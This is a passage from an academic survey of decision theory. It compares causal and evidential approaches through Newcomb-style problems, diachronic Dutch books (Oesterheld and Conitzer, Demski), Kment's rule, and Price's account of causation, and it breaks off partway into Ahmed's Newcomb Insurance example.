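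This answer seems incomplete, because Elga's proof applies to any credences, including those the agent has after deliberating. Suppose she has become certain that she will affirm D and still has credence 0.9 in it. Her credence in H is then at least 0.9. The argument for taking the $1,000 requires her to keep this credence when she supposes that she denies D. If she does, she must also suppose that D is probably false, because D and H cannot both be true if she denies D. Denying D then has at least a 0.9 chance of being right, so affirming it is no better. To get both verdicts, she apparently has to hold the past fixed in one problem but not in the other. Fusco tries to remain neutral about whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise.

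Fusco accepts Elga's proof as a result about agents who use the same credences in both problems. She argues that an agent who faces both at once and receives the combined payoffs is in a new problem, in which CDT need not recommend two-boxing. Her defence does not prevent Suzie from losing a dollar. If the laws are simply very good predictors, Betting on the Past is a Newcomb problem, and Fusco regards two-boxing as essential to CDT. A causalist who follows her would take Bet 1 and accept the loss.

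Joyce argued in 2016 that if D is true, the agent isn't really making a decision, because one of her apparent options is impossible. He concluded that she should consider only the possibility that D is false, however unlikely she thinks it is. Fusco concedes that there may be no real decision if the agent cannot choose which act she justifiably believes she will perform.

Kment thinks Joyce's rule gives absurd advice about some bets. Suppose a bet on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. A bet against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone who is almost sure of determinism should bet against it for the chance to win $1.

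### Holding the laws fixed as well

Kment agrees with Ahmed that Suzie should take Bet 2, but he does not accept EDT in general. He argues that an agent who is certain of a fact that her decision does not affect should remain certain of it whichever act she considers. The laws of nature are such facts. Suzie is certain that, given the laws, P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. She must remain certain of this when she evaluates Bet 1, so she cannot count on winning $10.

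His rule is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts, including the past. Let d be the agent's credence, on that assumption, that those facts settle whether she performs the act. The value of the act is then:

d × its evidential expected value if they settle it + (1 − d) × its causal expected value if they do not

Suzie should follow EDT if she is certain that they settle her choice (d = 1), and CDT if she is certain that they do not (d = 0).

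Sandgren and Williamson had proposed a simpler change: ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain would break the laws. This also favours Bet 2, but Kment shows that it fails in a variant with a coin that was tossed yesterday and had a 0.4 chance of heads. Raising her hand wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Suzie knows that P will be false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so her chances of winning are 0.4 and 0.6. But she could win or lose with either act without breaking any law, so the simpler rule excludes nothing and favours raising her hand, as CDT does. Kment's rule excludes the particular way of winning that she knows is impossible.

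His solution requires causalists to give up two-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent thinks the predictor is 99% reliable and has credence 0.5 that the opaque box contains the million. Her values for the two choices depend on whether she thinks the unaffected facts settle what she will do:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that they settle it | $990,000 | $11,000 |
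| Certain that they do not | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Kment therefore has to restrict the dominance principle. He allows it only if the agent's credences in the relevant states stay the same when she assumes that each option in turn is compatible with the unaffected facts.

Critics find the sudden change in the table implausible. Under Kment's rule, the agent should still take both boxes if she is certain that the past gave one of her options a 0.9999 chance without settling her choice. Kment replies that the credences his rule uses change abruptly when she becomes certain that the past settles her choice. This explains how the jump arises, but someone who finds the jump implausible may take it as a reason to reject the rule.

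The rule can also recommend a bet that usually loses. In one of Kment's examples, an agent has credence 0.6 that D is true and determines that she will deny it, 0.1 that D is true and determines that she will affirm it, and 0.3 that D is false and nothing determines her choice. To evaluate affirming, she sets aside the first possibility, which leaves a 1/4 chance (0.1/0.4) that D is true. To evaluate denying, she sets aside the second, which leaves a 1/3 chance (0.3/0.9) that D is false. Kment concludes that she should deny D, although her credence in it is 0.7. Her choice is no evidence about D, so people who take his advice will be wrong 70% of the time. He finds the verdict plausible on reflection, but an evidentialist can describe it as another expected loss.

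Kment does not claim to have solved the Frustrater or Dicing with Death. His rule also does little to resolve the Adversarial Offer. If a buyer is certain that nothing outside his influence settles his choice, his d is 0, so he follows CDT and buys a box.

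## Paying to avoid the Adversarial Offer

A follower of CDT who buys a box in the Adversarial Offer loses on average, but he may be lucky and find $3 in it. Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one by giving him an earlier choice. Their extended case, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, needs neither determinism, as Ahmed's bet on the past does, nor a perfect predictor. It takes place over three days:

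- On Sunday, the seller predicts what the buyer will do and fills the boxes as before. Her prediction has a 0.75 chance of being right.
- On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20.
- On Tuesday, if he has not paid, she offers him the two boxes at $1 each.

The buyer knows all of this from the start. He cannot commit himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, and the seller does not try to predict whether he will pay the fee. He can act in four ways:

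| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse, then buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Refuse, then buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Refuse both offers | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Refusing both offers is 20 cents better than paying the fee in every column. A follower of CDT nevertheless pays.

### Monday's calculation

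On Monday, the buyer is predicting what he will do on Tuesday rather than choosing a box, so CDT allows him to treat that future act as evidence about the boxes, just as an onlooker could. He knows that he will follow CDT and buy one of them. Whichever he buys has a 0.25 chance of containing $3, so refusing to pay the fee has an expected value of −$0.25, while paying it costs only $0.20.

His opinion of the boxes need not change overnight. Suppose that on both days he has the same credences as before, 0.4 for a prediction of each box and 0.2 for a prediction of neither. These fit a buyer who is sure to buy a box and equally likely to buy either, provided that four-fifths of the seller's mistakes are predictions that he will buy neither. On Tuesday, the causal formula values each box at +$0.80, because it considers what buying that box would bring him under each prediction. On Monday, he also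 takes into account which box he is likely to buy under each prediction. He has credence 0.75 that she predicted the box he will buy, so the causal expected value of refusing the fee is:

0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

If the buyer is certain that he will buy a box, he will pay any fee below 25 cents to avoid the offer. If he might decline the boxes, he will pay 20 cents only if he is more than 80% sure that he will buy. The seller would rather he refused to pay the fee, since she expects to make 25 cents from the boxes. If he pays the 20 cents, her profit is certain but smaller than what she would make on average.

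### Why a refund would not work

A simpler scheme would be to sell him a box for $1 and then offer to buy it back for 80 cents. Once he has bought the box, he thinks it is worth 75 cents, so he would accept. He would then have lost 20 cents whatever was in the box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reject this scheme because the buyer may foresee the refund. If he expects to return any box he buys, he will decline to buy one, because doing so would cost him 20 cents. The seller could keep the refund secret, but Oesterheld and Conitzer insist that the buyer must know all the rules. Maher used the same defence for people who do not conditionalise, arguing that an agent who foresees the later trade can avoid the earlier one.

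The same foresight costs him money when the seller offers to cancel in advance for a fee. He foresees an average loss of 25 cents on Tuesday, and on Monday he can prevent it only by paying the fee.

The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer, which answers another possible objection, that her extra knowledge keeps this from being a genuine Dutch book. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version with an outside predictor, the predictor fills the boxes and the seller never looks inside. She needs no private knowledge on Monday either, since she charges the same fee whatever the prediction was.

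### What the sure loss depends on

The table shows that the buyer should not end up paying the fee, however likely each prediction is. But he pays it only because he expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. EDT and CDT agree about that average loss, since on Monday he is predicting the purchase, not choosing it. They disagree about whether he should buy a box on Tuesday.

This argument improves in one respect on the argument from the single offer, because the follower of CDT himself uses the average loss and pays to avoid it. In the single-offer argument, a critic who cited that loss had to use credences conditional on the purchase, which a causalist refuses to use when deciding whether to buy.

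But if a causalist can show that the buyer should decline on Tuesday, the sure loss disappears as well. A buyer who judges each box by its lowest expected value under several probability distributions may decline both. He then expects to break even on Tuesday, so he has no reason to pay on Monday.

Milder caution can make things worse. A buyer who squares his probabilities, as in the example based on Solomon's version of CDT, values each box at $0.08 on Tuesday and buys one. If he expects this on Monday and applies the same rule, he values refusing the fee at −$1 + 0.25² × $3, or about −$0.81. He would therefore pay up to 81 cents to avoid a purchase that he will consider worthwhile the next day.

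Oesterheld and Conitzer also observe that the buyer would still pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. Given what he expects himself to do, paying is sensible, since it saves him an average of 5 cents. The sure loss alone therefore doesn't show which of his choices is at fault. Critics of CDT will blame the purchase he would have made on Tuesday, but they already condemned that choice in the single offer, and causalists may defend it as they did before.

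### A principle that blames the later choice

Spencer's principle about guaranteed sums implies that a rational buyer refuses the fee, because he can then decline the boxes and be sure of $0, whereas paying leaves him with −$0.20. Someone who knows that he will follow CDT pays the fee, so by this principle he is not fully rational.

Spencer does not object to the payment itself. In his example, he thinks a follower of CDT is right to accept $35 instead of facing the Frustrater, because she would almost always take an empty box. He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take one. His principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly. For instance, someone with a brain lesion that makes him pick the worst option would be wise to settle for less.

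A causalist might answer that the agent's earlier and later selves are like two players in a game who each choose rationally but do badly together. Spencer accepts this defence for some sequences of choices, but not for this one. If the agent thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, the plans that begin by facing the Frustrater have causal expected values of $50, $50 and $40. Her earlier and later selves would agree that all three are better than $35.

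The same is true of the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. With the credences above, refusing the fee and buying a particular box has a causal expected value of +$0.80 on both days. Refusing both offers is worth $0, and paying the fee is worth −$0.20. The Monday buyer and the Tuesday buyer want the same money and rank the plans in the same order, so the loss doesn't come from a conflict of interest between them.

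### Staying undecided on Tuesday

Schwarz denies that CDT leads to the purchase, since he thinks the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller cannot foresee which box the buyer will end up with, the buyer expects a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. As in the single offer, the buyer will then do better on average than a follower of EDT.

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention to do it, from merely performing it. This distinction helps explain how the buyer can buy a box while remaining undecided. If he cannot rationally choose, some process below the level of deliberation may select a box for him, and he then buys it without having chosen to.

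Schwarz's answer is less straightforward if the seller can foresee how this process will end, because neither deciding nor staying undecided is then stable. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz considers several views of such cases. Perhaps every option is forbidden, the theory gives no advice, or it is indeterminate which options are permitted. Alternatively, causalists could add a rule that selects one of the unstable options.

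This matters on Monday because the buyer needs to predict what he will do. If he accepts an added rule that favours declining, he will refuse to pay the fee. Without an added rule, he can base his prediction only on what he knows about his own habits. Schwarz agrees that the buyer should pay if, for some reason, he expects to buy a box, but is unsure how serious a problem this would be for CDT. Schwarz would be more troubled if CDT approved each of a series of choices that together guaranteed a loss. He thinks CDT does not do so here, because it never approves buying a box.

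Gallow, commenting on Schwarz's post, questions whether indecision should count as an option. If it did, he argues, the theory might both require the agent to be undecided and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't an extra option, but maintains that a theory that recommends it must account for what happens when a predictor punishes indecision.

They also disagree about what "orthodox CDT" means. Schwarz says he knows of nobody who has defended choosing by the credences one had before deliberating, even when one now knows that another act would be better, and he suggests calling that theory "strawman CDT". Gallow replies that he has heard people defend it in conversation, but he uses "orthodox CDT" for a different view, which he attributes to Armendt. On that view, an act is permissible at a time if and only if it has the highest causal expected value at that time.

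Even Gallow's orthodox theory never permits the buyer to decline. If he is confident that he will buy box 1, it forbids him to buy box 1 and requires him to buy box 2, and vice versa. If he expects to buy one of them, he will pay the fee on Monday. This is still a sure loss, but the loss is harder to blame on CDT's approval of the purchase, because he may expect to buy a box that the theory will forbid by the time he buys it.

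Another doubt concerns the buyer's forecast of what he will do after refusing to pay the fee. If CDT tells him to pay, refusing violates CDT, and he has to consider whether someone who had just violated it would follow it the next day. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz raises this problem for a similar argument by Ahmed. He notes that we cannot assume an agent would choose the same way after an irrational choice as after a rational one. The buyer will probably still pay, because one lapse need not lead to another and he only has to be more than 80% sure that he would still buy a box.

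### Does anything change overnight?

Causalists might say it is unfair to demand consistency between choices made at different times. CDT already recommends different things at different times in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain to make her prediction. Before the scan, the agent can still influence what goes into the opaque box, so CDT advises him to commit to one-boxing. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, he should be willing to pay up to $799,000 to make this commitment, the difference between the average winnings from one-boxing and two-boxing. After the scan, he can no longer influence what is in the box, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

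Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this conflict is not a strong objection to CDT, because the scan explains it. They add that evidentialists cannot fairly object, since EDT also gives conflicting advice before and after the agent sees the contents of the boxes in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In each case, an event changes what the agent's act can influence or what it is evidence of.

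They argue that nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and he cannot influence it on either day. He values the purchase differently on the two days only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. They regard this conflict as much worse than the one in Newcomb's problem, partly because it produces a Dutch book. Also, the agent who pays before the scan is paying for a chance of the million that he could not get by choosing differently later, whereas the buyer pays to avoid a loss that he could avoid for free the next day.

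Schwarz would say that something relevant changes between Monday and Tuesday, because the buyer gains control over whether to buy. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a related case of Ahmed's and argues that an agent directly controls only his present act, so he should treat his future acts like those of another person. When he evaluates a whole plan, he imagines having control that he does not have.

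This explains why he must rely on a forecast on Monday, but it doesn't justify the purchase. Someone who expects another person to waste his money might reasonably pay to stop him, without thinking that the other person is choosing well. Schwarz himself sees nothing attractive in the view that buying a box is right, so his defence of CDT rests mainly on denying that it recommends the purchase.

A causalist who does recommend the purchase could, with some justification, reject arguments from losses over time altogether. Diachronic Dutch books can support the *reflection principle*, which requires a person's present credences to agree with the ones he expects to have later. Christensen gives a counterexample to this principle, a man who knows that a drug will make him believe he can fly. Rachael Briggs proposed a test for which diachronic books reveal a fault. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*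 argues that her test sets the standard of coherence too high and misclassifies some cases in which people doubt themselves. A buyer who pays on Monday because he distrusts Tuesday's choice also doubts himself, so it is not obvious that his loss reveals a fault in his opinions on Monday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected value are Dutch books, and that it would be odd to accept Dutch books for that purpose only. But they urge caution about judging theories by sequences of choices, and say that more research is needed. They add that anyone who distrusts arguments from such sequences must still deal with the Adversarial Offer, which involves a single choice.

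They are similarly cautious in their conclusion. Although they consider Dutch books arguably more convincing than expected losses, they call the single offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT and extend the claim to the Dutch book only "to some extent". They seem right to give the single offer more weight. If the purchase on Tuesday is irrational, the single offer already counts against CDT, and if it is not, the sure loss gives no independent reason to think it is.

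### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The sure loss arises because CDT's advice on Monday conflicts with its advice on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a modified theory, *policy-CDT*, on which the buyer does on Tuesday whatever he would have committed himself to on Monday if he could. He compares the four complete plans in the table and does not pay the fee, because in every column refusing both offers is better than paying it.

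But avoiding the Dutch book may leave him poorer. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so the plan with the highest causal expected value is to refuse the fee and buy a box. He then loses 25 cents on average, instead of the 20 cents he would lose for certain by paying the fee. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that policy-CDT makes no difference to the single offer, because it involves only one choice.

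Requiring the plan to be ratifiable would also not make him refuse both offers, because declining the boxes is no more ratifiable as part of a plan than it was in the single offer.

It is also unclear when the policy should begin. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. Suppose policy-CDT tells him to follow the plan he would have committed to before his first decision. On Thursday, he could still have influenced the scan, so he would have committed to one-boxing, and policy-CDT tells him to one-box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would have come after the scan, and policy-CDT would have told him to take both boxes. Causalists may find it unacceptable that facing such a trivial choice should change what he ought to do on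 Saturday.

An earlier decision about whether to eat a peppermint would also change what the buyer should do under policy-CDT. Suppose he had made that decision on the Saturday before the seller made her prediction, and that her prediction would have reflected any commitment he had made by then. Committing to buy a particular box would have had an expected loss of 25 cents, because she would probably have left that box empty. Committing to refuse both offers would have cost nothing. Under policy-CDT, he should then refuse both, but only because he had faced the peppermint decision before she made her prediction.

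Another difficulty is that different people could make the two choices. Suppose the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the fee. They share a bank account and have the same beliefs. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays 20 cents to keep her husband away from the boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer do not know how policy-CDT should apply to the couple. If a policy covers only one person's choices, the husband makes a single choice and buys a box, so his wife still pays the fee and the couple still lose 20 cents. To prevent this, the theory would have to evaluate their choices together, although neither controls the other's. This husband and wife agree about everything, including how likely each box is to be empty, whereas Christensen's married couple have different opinions.

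## Buying and reselling a bet on one's own act

Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller makes her sure profit in one specially designed problem. In 2020, Abram Demski, a researcher in decision theory, revised an argument from his earlier post, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, and described how to construct a sure loss from any decision in which an act's causal and evidential expected values differ. In the revised version, a bookmaker offers to sell an agent a bet on one of the agent's own acts shortly before he decides, and offers to buy it back for half the price as he acts. A follower of CDT values the bet differently at those two moments, so he accepts both offers.

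For example, suppose a predictor has put $20 in whichever of two boxes, A or B, she expected the agent not to take. Her predictions are right 80% of the time. The agent may take one box for free, and he thinks he is equally likely to take either, so his credence that the money is in A is 0.5. The causal expected value of taking A is therefore 0.5 × $20, or $10. But if he takes A, the chance that it contains the money is only 0.2, so the evidential expected value of taking A is 0.2 × $20, or $4. The same figures apply to B.

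### Two prices for one ticket

The bookmaker offers him a ticket. If he takes box A, she pays him $10 minus the box's contents, so he receives $10 if the box is empty and owes her $10 if it contains $20. If he takes box B, the ticket is void.

Before he decides, he can only predict which box he will take, so CDT allows him to use conditional credences, as it did for the buyer on Monday in the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out. The ticket is worth 0.5 × ($10 − $4), or $3, so he buys it for $1.

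As he chooses a box, the bookmaker offers him 50 cents for the ticket. He now has four options, with these causal expected values:

| | Keep the ticket | Sell the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $10 | $10.50 |
| Take box B | $10 | $10.50 |

The ticket adds nothing to the value of taking A, because the average contents of the box are $10 under the causal formula and $10 − $10 is zero, and it adds nothing to the value of taking B, because it would then be void. He therefore sells it, and the two trades cost him 50 cents whichever box he takes and whatever is inside. The contents of his box may still leave him with a profit, but he would have had 50 cents more if he had taken the same box without trading.

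The proof works the same way for any act a. Let P(a) be the agent's credence that he will perform a, C(a) its causal expected value, E(a) its evidential expected value, and U the amount he actually gets from the original decision. Suppose that C(a) is greater than E(a). The ticket pays C(a) − U if he performs a and is void otherwise.

1. Before the decision, he expects U to average E(a) if he performs a. The ticket is therefore worth P(a) × (C(a) − E(a)), which is positive. The bookmaker chooses a sum d small enough that 2d is less than this, and he buys the ticket for 2d.
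2. During the decision, the causal formula puts the average of U at C(a) if he performs a, so the ticket is worth C(a) − C(a), or zero. With any other act it is void. Selling it for d improves every option by d, so he sells.
3. The bookmaker has the ticket back, and he is poorer by d.

If E(a) is greater than C(a), the ticket pays U − C(a) instead, and the steps are the same. The bookmaker needs to know only C(a), E(a) and P(a). The agent also knows these, so the bookmaker has no private information.

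A follower of EDT would not accept both offers and then take A. He expects A to contain $4 on average if he takes it, so he values the ticket at $6 and would not sell it for 50 cents. In this example, the average loss from selling the ticket is much larger than the sure loss of 50 cents. Anyone who takes A and keeps the ticket gets $10 from the two together, whether the box is full or empty. By selling the ticket, the follower of CDT gives up that certain $10 for 50 cents plus a box that is empty four times out of five. A causalist will reject the $4 average, but the sure loss of 50 cents doesn't depend on any probability.

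### If he foresees the resale

The agent may foresee the second trade, like the buyer who expects a refund in the Adversarial Offer. If he knows he will sell the ticket for 50 cents, he should not pay $1 for it.

Demski's earlier post gets around this by having the bookmaker make the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. If he has not bought the ticket, she offers him 50 cents to issue one to her, which would oblige him to pay her $10 minus the contents of A if he takes that box. When he chooses a box, he will value this obligation at zero and accept. Beforehand, he values it at −$3, so he expects to lose $2.50. Buying a ticket now limits his loss to 50 cents, so he pays the $1 even though he knows exactly what will happen.

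He pays for the same reason that the follower of CDT paid 20 cents to avoid the Adversarial Offer, so a critic still has to show that the later choice is the irrational one. The advantage of Demski's construction is that the bookmaker can add it to any problem in which the two expected values differ.

### Why the first version failed

In Demski's first version, the bets came in the opposite order. The agent made a side bet as part of his act, when he would use causal expectations, and reversed it immediately afterwards, when he would use ordinary credences. The ticket on survival in Death in Damascus works the same way.

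A commenter called Diffractor showed that the method does not work for acts the agent would normally avoid. Suppose a program can go left, for a payoff of 0, or right, for a payoff of −10. It prefers left and will go right only if a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits, which lowers its payoff by another 1,000. The causal expected value of going right is about −10, but the evidential expected value is about −1,010. To exploit this difference, the bookmaker has to get the program to go right while betting. She could charge it 1 for a bet that pays 12 if it goes right without being hit. But going right is then its best option, so it is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the difference disappears.

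Demski responded by putting the bet on conditional credences first. The bookmaker can then sell the program a ticket that pays 1,000 if the program goes right after a cosmic ray, without giving it any reason to go right. If the chance of that outcome is one in a million, the ticket is worth 0.001, so the bookmaker can make only a tiny profit.

### Acts the agent might perform

In general, the ticket's value is proportional to P(a). If P(a) is zero, the ticket is worthless and the usual definition of E(a) divides by zero, so the argument cannot start. Newcomb's problem shows how the sums change as P(a) falls. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time and that the bookmaker sells a ticket on one-boxing. Its value depends on how likely the agent thinks he is to take one box:

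| Credence that he will one-box | E(a) − C(a) | Value of the ticket in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.1 | $720,000 | $72,000 |
| 0.01 | $792,000 | $7,920 |
| 0.0001 | $799,920 | about $80 |

The less likely the agent is to one-box, the more EDT and CDT disagree about the value of one-boxing, and the less the bookmaker can win. By the usual standard for Dutch books, any sure loss is a fault, however small. Demski is more lenient because agents with limited time and computing power can't avoid every sure loss. He thinks they should avoid losing money without limit, so they may tolerate a disagreement about an unlikely act for longer. But he adds that agents who care about the future and don't suspect a trap have a reason to try such an act, because learning which estimate is right would be valuable.

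Levi and Spohn would reject the first step, since they deny that a deliberating agent has usable credences about his own acts. Demski mentions a reply in which an imp on the agent's shoulder watches him and bets on what he will do. If ordinary probability applies to the imp's opinions, it is unclear why it should not apply to the agent's. But another commenter pointed out that the imp never has to choose an act, so it would have no reason to sell its ticket. Demski does not rely much on this example.

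### An agent who knows what he will do

A committed two-boxer may be certain that he will take both boxes. His credence in one-boxing is then zero, so the bookmaker can't sell him a ticket on it. Selling him a ticket on two-boxing doesn't help her either, because his credence that the opaque box contains the million is then 0.1, and both theories value two-boxing at $101,000. They disagree only about the value of one-boxing.

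Demski concedes that his argument does not apply to such a person, but he doubts that this helps CDT much. In Death in Damascus and the two-box problem above, the agent cannot become certain of either act by following CDT, because the other would then look better. Even where CDT has a stable recommendation, a real agent may not know what it is until he has finished calculating.

Demski also distinguishes a decision theory from the people who follow it. CDT is supposed to say what anyone ought to do, including people who are unsure whether they will follow its advice. Causalists rely on this when they use the smoking example against EDT, because a consistent follower of either theory would be unlikely to face the problem in that form. Demski argues that they therefore have little reason to object when critics judge CDT by its advice to an agent who might one-box.

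Demski tries to extend the argument to acts with zero probability by assuming that E(a) is defined for them in some other way. The bookmaker would pay the agent a little to hold a ticket on the act and then charge him to cancel it. She cannot guarantee a profit, because the agent will do something else and keep her payment. But CDT would still rank performing the act and paying to cancel the ticket above performing it and keeping the ticket. Demski calls this result only "moderately damning", since CDT recommends neither option.

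### Mennen's objection

Alex Mennen, commenting on the revised argument, asks where an agent's uncertainty about his own acts comes from. It might come from random exploration, since some learning programs occasionally perform a random act instead of the one they chose, so that every act keeps a small probability. If such a program buys a ticket on an act it does not intend to perform, it will choose its favourite act and sell the ticket as part of that choice. But when the random device overrides the choice, it also prevents the sale, so the program still has the ticket in the one case where it pays. The program loses money most of the time and wins occasionally, as the buyer of any bet may.

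Mennen then lets the program decide what to do with the ticket if the device forces the unwanted act on it. He thinks the program should keep the ticket. C(a) is the expected result of *choosing* act a, so the program cannot use C(a) to value the ticket when it has chosen another act and the device forces it to perform a.

Demski replies that although the program avoids the sure loss, CDT recommends the trades that produce the loss. This reply is convincing only if CDT should evaluate the act performed and ignore how it came about. Another commenter's example suggests that how the act came about matters. Someone who would never choose to press a button buys insurance against having a seizure and pressing it. He has no reason to sell the insurance when he decides not to press the button, because the seizure may still happen. A causalist can treat the seizure as part of the person's circumstances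 and apply CDT only to his decision. The two-box problem avoids this difficulty because the agent is uncertain about which box he will choose, not about whether something will interfere with his choice.

His uncertainty might also come from information he expects to receive before he acts. Mennen points out that C(a) may then change after he has bought the ticket. If the ticket pays $10 minus the contents of A, and he learns something that lowers the causal expected value of taking A to $7, the ticket is worth $3 if he takes A, and he will not sell it for 50 cents. The bookmaker could instead base the ticket on the value of C(a) at the moment of choice. Mennen thinks the agent would then refuse to buy, since he would expect the ticket to be worth something only if he performed an act he considered inferior at that moment.

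Demski's setup excludes new evidence between the trades. He answers that an agent with all the evidence may still be unsure which act its own calculation will favour. It is less clear whether the agent still faces a sure loss if finishing that calculation also changes C(a).

### Bets that leave the choice alone

The proof assumes that the agent's credence in each act stays the same when the bookmaker adds her offers. This assumption could fail, because a ticket on an act could give him a reason to perform it. Demski says the stakes can be as small as necessary, for instance a thousandth of the original sums, because a tiny bet will not outweigh a larger difference between two acts.

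He notices that this answer fails when two acts are tied, as they are in the two-box problem and in Death in Damascus at equilibrium. He can reply instead that, while the agent is choosing, the ticket adds nothing to either act and the sale adds 50 cents to both, so the tie remains. He admits that the matter is not completely settled, but points out that ordinary Dutch books make a similar assumption. People bet on elections in which they can vote, and usually nobody asks whether the bet will change how they vote.

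### Choosing and believing

One commenter objects that CDT is a rule for choosing acts, not for forming beliefs. Even while he is deciding, the agent believes that box A will contain $4 on average if he takes it, not $10. If people should bet according to their beliefs, he should keep the ticket.

Fusco likewise distinguishes learning that one has performed an act from bringing something about by performing it, and uses conditional credences only for learning. Demski accepts that bets made in advance should follow the agent's ordinary credences. But he says a sale made as part of the act belongs to the choice, so a follower of CDT must evaluate it causally. The agent then has the four options in the table, and CDT ranks both options that include a sale above both that do not.

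This reply seems correct, but it makes the argument depend on exact timing. The agent values the ticket at $3 a minute before choosing and at $6 a minute after taking A. He will accept 50 cents for it only if he has taken B, so the bookmaker must tie her offer to the act itself.

The agent's loss also can't be explained as a change of mind for a good reason, even if he has learned which act he is choosing by the time he sells. He sells whether he takes A or B, so he could have known in advance that he would not want the ticket. Demski denies that the agent has learned anything, since the agent only considers each act in turn.

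### Agreement without a winner

Demski uses "CDT" broadly, for any theory that evaluates an act by supposing it in some way other than by conditional credences, whether or not physical causes are involved. He concludes that such a theory's values should match the evidential values for every act the agent might perform, but not that EDT is right.

Demski keeps the two methods separate partly because causal values can be defined for acts with zero probability. He also has in mind a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if a flaw in the agent's logic leads it to cross. An agent that judges crossing by what it can prove from the assumption that it crosses may conclude that the bridge will explode, and so refuse to use a safe bridge. Demski thinks an agent with a separate method of supposing acts can avoid this mistake and still give the same values as EDT to acts it might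 perform.

Agreement alone does not determine which theory must change. In the two-box problem, a causalist could lower his value for A to $4, or an evidentialist could raise his to $10. Either change would make the ticket worthless in advance. Schwarz mentions philosophers who would favour changing the evidentialist's value, since they think a deliberating agent should treat his acts as evidentially independent of the past. Demski favours changing the causalist's value, and thinks an adequate account of causal dependence must include the correlation between a choice and a prediction based on the same reasoning.

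Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, reaches a similar view without a bookmaker. He starts from Lewis's account of objective chance, in which someone who knows that a coin is fair should normally have credence 0.5 in heads, but may depart from this if she has "inadmissible evidence", such as a trustworthy crystal ball that shows how the coin will land. Price sees Newcomb problems as cases of the same kind, in which the special evidence concerns what will be true if the agent performs a given act. He argues that Lewis was inconsistent to let such evidence override beliefs about chance but not beliefs about causes.

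Ned Hall suggested that all evidence should count as admissible. If the crystal ball is reliable, the coin's chance of landing heads was not 0.5. Price extends this idea to causation. If taking box A remains good evidence that it is empty, even for the person deciding whether to take it, then whether the box is empty depends causally on his choice, though in an unusual way. In Price's view, part of what it means to believe that one thing causes another is that the belief constrains the conditional credences EDT uses. On this view, CDT and EDT are the objective and subjective sides of one theory. Price recommends one-boxing in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and two-boxing in more realistic ones, where he thinks evidentialists should agree with causalists.

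He expects critics to call this a verbal trick, since relabelling a correlation as a cause cannot make an irrational act rational. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, answer by asking why causes should matter to choice. They adapt an example from Michael Dummett, in which a man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope contains no bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Suppose saying the word costs him tuppence. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying it, and later described such cases as bringing about the past. An orthodox causalist says the man wastes tuppence each time, because the contents of the envelope are already settled.

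Price and Liu argue that the causalist faces a dilemma. If she defines causes without mentioning rational action, for instance by requiring them to come no later than their effects, she must explain why people should be guided by such causes when a reliable correlation would serve them better. If she defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as means, she must decide whether saying "Click!" is rational before deciding whether it is a cause. CDT would then give no independent advice in exactly the cases where it disagrees with EDT.

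A causalist can accept the first half of the dilemma and answer that the past is beyond the man's control, so the correlation should not guide him. In Demski's argument, acting on that answer loses the agent money, but only if he has some credence that he will perform the disputed act and the bookmaker can buy back the ticket while he is choosing. Price's argument needs neither condition, but it requires the causalist to revise her idea of causation, whereas Demski's requires her only to trade with the bookmaker.

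## Sequences of choices that are worse than an alternative

Demski's bookmaker profits from a follower of CDT by trading with him twice. Ahmed had already used pairs of choices against CDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), partly to attack the dominance argument for two-boxing. Causalists say that a one-boxer is mistaken because he knows that taking both boxes would have brought him $1,000 more. Ahmed thinks this argument relies on the general principle that nobody should choose an option if he knows of a specific alternative that would have left him better off. He thinks that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices must also accept it for sequences, and that CDT recommends sequences that violate it.

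His example is called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. After the agent has chosen, but before anyone opens the opaque box, he must bet on whether she predicted his choice correctly. If he bets that she was right, he wins $25 or loses $75. If he bets that she was wrong, he wins $75 or loses $25. Suppose that she is right 95% of the time, whichever choice he makes. The last column gives the evidential expected value of each sequence:

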